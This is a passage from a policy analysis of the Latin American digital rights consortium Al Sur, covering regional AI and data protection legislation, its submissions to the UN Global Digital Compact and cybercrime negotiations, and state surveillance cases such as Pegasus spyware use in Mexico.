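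This is close to Al Sur's conclusion, but Derechos Digitales is an influential member of the consortium, so its agreement is weak confirmation. Gutiérrez and Hurtado's database is a more independent check. In July 2026 it contained 716 regulatory instruments on AI, both bills and rules in force, from 23 Latin American and Caribbean countries and territories.

| Type of instrument | Number |
|---|---|
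| General AI rules | 109 |
| AI rules on one specific subject | 268 |
| Other rules with a substantial part on AI | 166 |
| Rules authorizing AI in a sector such as health | 91 |
| Rules that mention AI in passing | 82 |

Instruments on one subject outnumber general ones by about two and a half to one, which supports Al Sur's description. Only 113 of the 716 had been approved, while 423 were pending and 165 had been shelved. The boom may be ending, since governments and legislators started 206 instruments in 2025 but only 26 in the first half of 2026, though the database may not yet include all the recent ones.

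Gutiérrez and Hurtado view narrow laws much more favourably than Al Sur does. They argue that small reforms pass more easily and take effect sooner, and that existing law already covers many problems that AI creates. In Chile, for example, the consumer agency told businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with a chatbot, and businesses have largely complied. The country's transparency council found that algorithms were allocating some social benefits without the recipients knowing or being able to appeal, which led to channels for explanations and appeals. However, Chilean labour inspectors have been able to examine delivery and ride-hailing platforms' algorithms since 2022, and the legal scholar Danielle Zaror knew of no case in which they had done so.

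A narrow law can therefore work well if it responds to a problem that someone has investigated. Al Sur's criticism is fair for 25 overlapping bills about the same scandal, but less so for the Chilean rules. Al Sur also criticized the large number of bills on sexual deepfakes, yet about two years later its member Derechos Digitales listed technology-facilitated gender violence as neglected. These complaints can both be right if the bills mostly punish offenders and do little to prevent abuse or help victims.

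It is harder to establish why the general bills stalled. According to Rizzo (2026), in *Regulación de la IA en América Latina*, Derechos Digitales blames geopolitical tensions and lobbying by large technology companies. The Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública describes how such companies approach officials through law firms and industry associations, which host conferences, produce studies and submit policy proposals. These practices are legal, and they show that the companies have access to officials, but not that they stopped a particular bill.

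Brazil is a difficult case for this explanation. Vilanova (2026) reports in *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* that the Chamber passed a bill on 3 December 2026 to prevent large platforms from favouring their own products. Companies that could block any unwelcome bill would presumably have blocked this one, though they may have cared more about the AI bill or be counting on the Senate to reject this one. Lobbying probably contributed to the delays, but disagreement between the two chambers is a simpler explanation for the postponement in June.

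### Light or strict regulation

Some lawyers in the region want fewer rules. In *Latin America unlikely to see EU style AI regulation practitioners say*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one practitioner argues that strict regulation would endanger investment. Europe can impose demanding rules because companies want access to its market, but Latin America has less leverage. Others interviewed suggest adapting existing laws and attracting investment in infrastructure such as data centres.

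The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments in the region, has published a more moderate argument. In *An Enabling Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, Levy Yeyati (2025) presents well-designed regulation as a way to build trust and attract investment, not only as a constraint. In *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* (2025), a commentary for the American think tank Brookings, he calls the region a natural "sandbox" for AI governance because it has fewer old systems to replace, a growing technology sector and a tradition of regulation based on social rights.

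The two sides disagree about some facts, including whether strict AI rules would drive investors away. Neither offers a measurement that would settle it. The argument about leverage is plausible for Paraguay, but less so for Brazil, which has more than 200 million people. The two sides also disagree about how urgent the harms are. Al Sur has the better evidence on this question, since its surveys document systems already in use and people in Buenos Aires have been wrongfully detained. That evidence supports strict rules for police cameras, but it is of little help in deciding whether a company needs an impact assessment for software that sorts invoices.

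The two sides also have different priorities, so better evidence would not end the dispute. Levy Yeyati sees rules partly as a way to encourage people and businesses to adopt AI. Al Sur's first concern is the people a system might harm, and it would presumably accept slower adoption to protect them. Sandboxes illustrate the difference, because a bank can volunteer to test a lending tool under supervision, while a city may test cameras on passers-by who never agreed to take part.

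Many on both sides dislike the idea of copying Europe, for different reasons. Al Sur thinks an imported law misses local harms, Arias Rivera thinks the state couldn't enforce it, and the business-minded lawyers fear its cost. Yet in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the Chilean lawyer Ambrosy describes the regional agenda as a broad, risk-based framework inspired by Europe. The prediction that the region won't get European-style regulation could still be right, because legislators can keep proposing such laws without passing them.

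In Chile, for example, the government rewrote the general AI bill in 2024, largely on the European model. President José Antonio Kast's government does not want to continue with that version and has announced a replacement, whose contents were still unknown in July 2026. According to Zaror, enthusiasm is low across the political spectrum, while proposals to protect children online and punish AI impersonation have more support.

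### Data protection law

Data protection law may therefore matter more than a general AI law for some time. It applies to any system that uses personal data, whether or not it mentions AI. That includes facial recognition, for which Al Sur's surveys found few specific rules. In Buenos Aires, a limit on reusing civil registry photographs might have prevented the unauthorized searches, provided a regulator could inspect the records and the law did not exempt the police.

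Three countries where Al Sur has members are at different stages of developing data protection law, according to *Protección de datos*, a September 2026 Derechos Digitales column by Juan Manuel García.

**Paraguay** adopted its first comprehensive data protection law, Law 7593, on 27 November 2025. The law applies to both public and private organizations. Until then, Paraguay had regulated data protection through its rules on credit information, so the three Paraguayan facial recognition projects in Al Sur's 2021 survey began without a general data protection law. Law 7593 followed four years of civil society campaigning, so digital rights groups seem more likely to have influenced it than any of the AI bills, though the length of the campaign doesn't show which clauses the campaigners won.

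**Chile** passed a long-awaited reform of its data protection law in 2024, and the new rules were due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The timing is useful because Chile had more facial recognition initiatives than any other country in Al Sur's first survey, and its general AI bill has stalled.

Argentina's data protection law is more than two decades old. Congress has several bills that would strengthen protection, and a government proposal that Derechos Digitales considers a step backwards. The debate was deadlocked in September.

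## Submissions to international bodies and statements on state spying

Al Sur also tries to influence international rules, usually by answering public consultations. Its most substantial known effort concerned the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The Compact is not a treaty, so governments face no legal penalty for ignoring it, but campaigners can quote it in national debates.

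### What Al Sur asked for in the Compact

Al Sur's members drafted a written submission in a series of joint meetings and dated it April 2023. Derechos Digitales posted it on 10 May. The members describe it as the product of six years of shared work and more than 20 joint publications, which would mean they began working together in about 2017.

Al Sur wanted governments to get a judge's permission before any intrusion on privacy and to check for human rights risks before buying surveillance technology. It also wanted oversight bodies to have unrestricted access to the information, premises and equipment they need for an audit. It asked for a moratorium on hacking tools, malware, drones and biometric technologies that fail basic human rights criteria. The moratorium was milder than the ban on facial recognition in public spaces that Al Sur called for in its 2025 survey, since a government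 could resume using a tool once it met the criteria.

Al Sur asked for human rights impact assessments before anyone develops, buys or deploys an AI system. The assessments would cover economic, social and environmental rights as well as privacy, and people without internet access could take part offline. Outside evaluators would review public systems at several stages, and suppliers would publish the risks they found and the data they used. Al Sur wanted UN bodies to follow the same rules when they buy or finance AI.

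According to the connectivity section of the text that Derechos Digitales hosts, fewer than half the people in Latin America and the Caribbean had fixed broadband, and only 9.9% had high-quality fibre at home. Al Sur wanted support for community-run networks and limits on "zero-rating", where mobile operators don't charge for data used by chosen apps. It also wanted closer supervision of universal service funds, which telecommunications companies usually pay into so that poor and remote areas get coverage. In Paraguay, according to Al Sur member TEDIC, such a fund had paid for facial recognition cameras in the capital.

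Gender appears throughout the written submission, for example in requests about the online harassment of women journalists and politicians. It was much more prominent in the statement Paloma Lara-Castro delivered for Al Sur at a UN consultation on 1 March 2024. She made the digital rights of women and LGBTQIA+ people one of three main recommendations, and asked negotiators to consider gender in every part of the Compact and to make it a separate objective.

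Lara-Castro repeated the call for a moratorium in a passage about censorship, online violence and anonymous speech. She did not mention spyware or facial recognition, so a delegate who had not read the written submission might not have known which systems she wanted governments to stop using.

### What governments adopted

| Al Sur's request | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Consider gender throughout, and make it a separate objective | A general principle on gender equality, but none of the five objectives is devoted to it |
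| Require human rights impact assessments before AI is developed, bought or used | A call on technology companies to carry out such assessments |
| Require a judge's permission for surveillance, and suspend tools that fail basic criteria | A promise that laws on surveillance will comply with international law |
| Connect everyone, including schools | A commitment to connect all schools |

Al Sur gained least on surveillance. The Compact contains no moratorium, and the governments' promise to comply with international law adds little because that law already bound them. On AI, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governance, neither of which Al Sur had requested. Al Sur had asked richer economies to help regions such as Latin America build skills, and South Centre (2025), a think tank of developing countries, finds that the Compact emphasizes international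 cooperation throughout.

Even the close matches are poor evidence of influence. The UN had suggested connecting schools as a topic for submissions, so it was on the agenda before Al Sur wrote anything. On spying, Amnesty International's *Global Digital Compact* presents a joint submission by 55 organizations about unlawful targeted surveillance. On gender, Derechos Digitales' *Global Digital Compact* lists feminist principles from September 2023 that drew on several UN and civil society processes.

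One sentence in Al Sur's submission is also almost identical to one from APC, an international network of digital rights groups, which told the UN that "greater commitments are urgent" to bring human rights standards into digital policy. Derechos Digitales has written other UN submissions with APC, which may explain the overlap. If the phrase had reached the final text, the wording alone would not have shown which group it came from.

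Al Sur may still have helped, since negotiators might take a request more seriously when many groups make it. Showing that would require a negotiator's account, or a change between drafts that matched a proposal only Al Sur had made.

### Cybercrime treaties

Al Sur took a much blunter position on 29 August 2024, when it urged Latin American states not to adopt or ratify the first UN convention on cybercrime, according to R3D (2024). Negotiators had agreed on the text earlier that month. The appeal is the only known public statement Al Sur has made in its own name against a specific extension of state surveillance powers.

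A year earlier, some members were still trying to improve the treaty. Derechos Digitales, R3D, IPANDETEC and Hiperderecho sent detailed amendments to the sixth negotiating session. They said they were part of Al Sur but signed only for themselves.

The four groups objected most strongly to draft Article 17, which would have required states to punish offences defined in other international treaties when people committed them using technology. They warned that this could bring back offences that negotiators had removed from the draft and apply treaties to states that had never accepted them. Article 4 of the final convention is a narrower version that covers only UN treaties the state has joined. This answers part of the objection, but it is unclear whose arguments persuaded the negotiators.

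Other amendments sought to protect security researchers, who often probe computer systems to find flaws before criminals do. The draft made unauthorized access a crime if the person had "dishonest intent". The groups proposed "malicious intent" instead, along with a requirement of material harm, so that a prosecutor could not treat a researcher's unwelcome discovery as an attack. They also wanted a country to help with a foreign investigation only if the act was a crime in both countries.

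Police may need evidence of a local crime that is stored on a server abroad, and formal requests for it can be slow. Al Sur's Compact submission accepts cross-border investigations if a judge first authorizes access to data identifying an internet user. EFF (2024) argues that the UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, gives police broad powers to share data across borders without strong enough privacy safeguards, and that this is especially dangerous in Latin America, where oversight is often weak.

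Al Sur also helped EFF produce a guide to an earlier agreement, the second protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which Chile and Colombia have signed. The guide criticizes the protocol for making new police powers mandatory while leaving many human rights protections optional.

### Other UN and Inter-American submissions

Al Sur's members had worked together at the UN before the Compact. Nine of them, all except CELE and InternetLab, responded to an inquiry into the surveillance industry by David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who published his report in 2019. Coding Rights' *The acquisition and abuse of private surveillance technologies in Latin America* presents the response as a submission by the nine organizations. It describes secret purchases and cases of spying on activists, and criticizes the failure to hold anyone to account. Al Sur's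 website hosts a paper on the same inquiry. In 2020 Al Sur sent a report on connectivity to the UN's International Telecommunication Union.

In August 2025 Al Sur signed the joint contribution to the Tenth Summit of the Americas. The English version on EFF's website has 26 signatories, including "Consorcio Al Sur" and, separately, five of its members. The credits in the Spanish original, CELE's *Aportación Conjunta de Organizaciones de la Sociedad Civil y Academia* (2025), begin with Article 19, CELE and Derechos Digitales, so Al Sur probably did not lead the contribution.

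The signatories' most original request was for development banks to stop financing digital surveillance systems in the Americas until someone had reviewed and published the evidence on them. This might work faster than a national ban because a bank can refuse a loan without waiting for legislation. It would not have stopped the Chinese gift to Panama or purchases cities make from their own budgets. The signatories also asked governments not to train AI on personal data from public services without people's explicit consent. The Dominican Republic was due to host the summit in December 2025 but postponed it.

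Al Sur does not appear to have taken part in its own name in the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a regional position paper for the meeting, has 18 endorsing organizations, including IPANDETEC but not Al Sur. It calls for a ban on mass biometric surveillance and on remote biometric identification in public spaces, which is very close to Al Sur's 2025 demand. Derechos Digitales lists two other submissions, a joint one in April and one by the Global South Alliance in May, and neither title mentions the consortium.

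The members also answered separately when the Inter-American Commission's special rapporteur for freedom of expression held a consultation on AI and human rights in early 2026. Derechos Digitales replied in *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), and CELE in *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026). The Mexican group R3D reports in *Comentarios al cuestionario del impacto de la IA en los DDHH* that authorities use AI for surveillance, public services and tax inspection, and have cited national security to classify information about its purposes and limits. Separate answers can include this kind of national detail, but they don't give the rapporteur a position agreed by all eleven organizations.

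### Who uses the surveys

The clearest international use of Al Sur's two facial recognition surveys is in a submission by one of its members, Derechos Digitales. In November 2025 Camacho Gutiérrez cited both surveys in the organization's submission to Gina Romero, the UN special rapporteur on freedom of assembly and association. She used them to support the general claims that Latin American countries regulate the technology too little and that authorities introduce it without consulting the public. Her evidence about protests came mainly from press reports and other organizations.

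One of her cases also shows how hard it is to count such systems. In November 2019 Colombian police announced that cameras on a helicopter would use facial recognition to identify people causing disorder at protests. When civil society groups asked for details, the police replied that they were still testing the system and had not deployed it. The prosecutor's office said it had not identified any protesters with the system. The Colombian legal research centre Dejusticia concluded that the announcement was an attempt to discourage protest. A survey that includes planned and trial systems could list this one correctly and still mislead readers about what the police could do.

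Romero presented her report to the UN Human Rights Council in June 2026. According to Computer Weekly, the report drew on testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states. Romero explains in Tech Policy Press' *The quiet erosion of collective action under digital surveillance* that she wanted to give courts a way to assess the "chilling effects" of surveillance, which they had often dismissed as too subjective. It is unclear whether her report cites Al Sur.

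The same is true of the Inter-American Commission's report on digital surveillance and freedom of expression, dated September 2025. The commission published it on 9 October, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*, and called on states to give effect to the right to informational self-determination. This fits Al Sur's views, but the Inter-American Court had already recognized that right in a 2023 judgment against Colombia.

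Derechos Digitales (2022) had earlier used Al Sur's study of 16 pandemic technologies in evidence to the UN human rights office. As with the 2025 submission, a consortium member submitted the research to an official body, and there is no confirmed case of the body then citing it.

### Spyware

Al Sur has said little about spyware as a consortium. Its Compact submission asked for a moratorium and mentioned press reports of spyware attacks in Mexico and El Salvador, but the consortium is not known to have issued a statement on a particular spying case. Some members also raised surveillance technology at a hearing of the Inter-American Commission shortly before April 2023. They argued that existing standards do too little to prevent abuse, because courts usually examine a violation only after it has happened.

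The best-known investigation involving a member is *Ejército Espía* ("The Spying Army"), which R3D published in October 2022 with Article 19 and the Mexican digital security organization SocialTIC, neither of which belongs to Al Sur. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, examined the victims' phones and found that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, had been used against at least two journalists and one human rights defender between 2019 and 2021.

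The phone analysis could show that Pegasus had been used but not who was using it, so the investigators relied on documents to identify the user. NSO had given the company Comercializadora Antsua the exclusive right to represent it before Mexico's defence ministry from March 2018 until at least December 2019. In April 2019 the ministry hired Antsua to provide a "remote information monitoring system", and later concealed the contract from auditors, prosecutors and R3D. All three victims had worked on human rights violations by the armed forces, which suggests a motive. ARTICLE 19's *New cases of espionage with Pegasus in Mexico must not go unpunished* calls the army's responsibility highly probable. That seems fair, although Antsua's known authorization covers only the first part of the period of the spying.

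They demanded an independent international investigation and legal reform, and Article 19 announced a criminal complaint against the Defense Ministry, according to Mexico News Daily's *Journalists and NGOs file spyware criminal complaint against Defense Ministry*. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador maintained that his government "spies on no one". The UN human rights office in Mexico responded that the state had a duty to clarify the extent of civilian and military surveillance, according to Puntualizando's *ONU condena espionaje del Ejército mexicano a periodistas y activistas*. In March 2023, the press freedom organization CPJ condemned the authorities after new reports that they had monitored conversations between reporters and Raymundo Ramos, one of the victims (CPJ, 2023).

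Spyware would be much harder for Al Sur to survey than facial recognition, because cities often announce their cameras and some contracts are public. SocialTIC's *Inteligencias intrusivas* (2026), a study of surveillance technology in three countries, describes markets designed to leave no trace and reports that governments of both left and right are expanding their capabilities. If researchers had sent Al Sur's standard questions to the defence ministry in 2019, they would probably have learned nothing about the Antsua contract.
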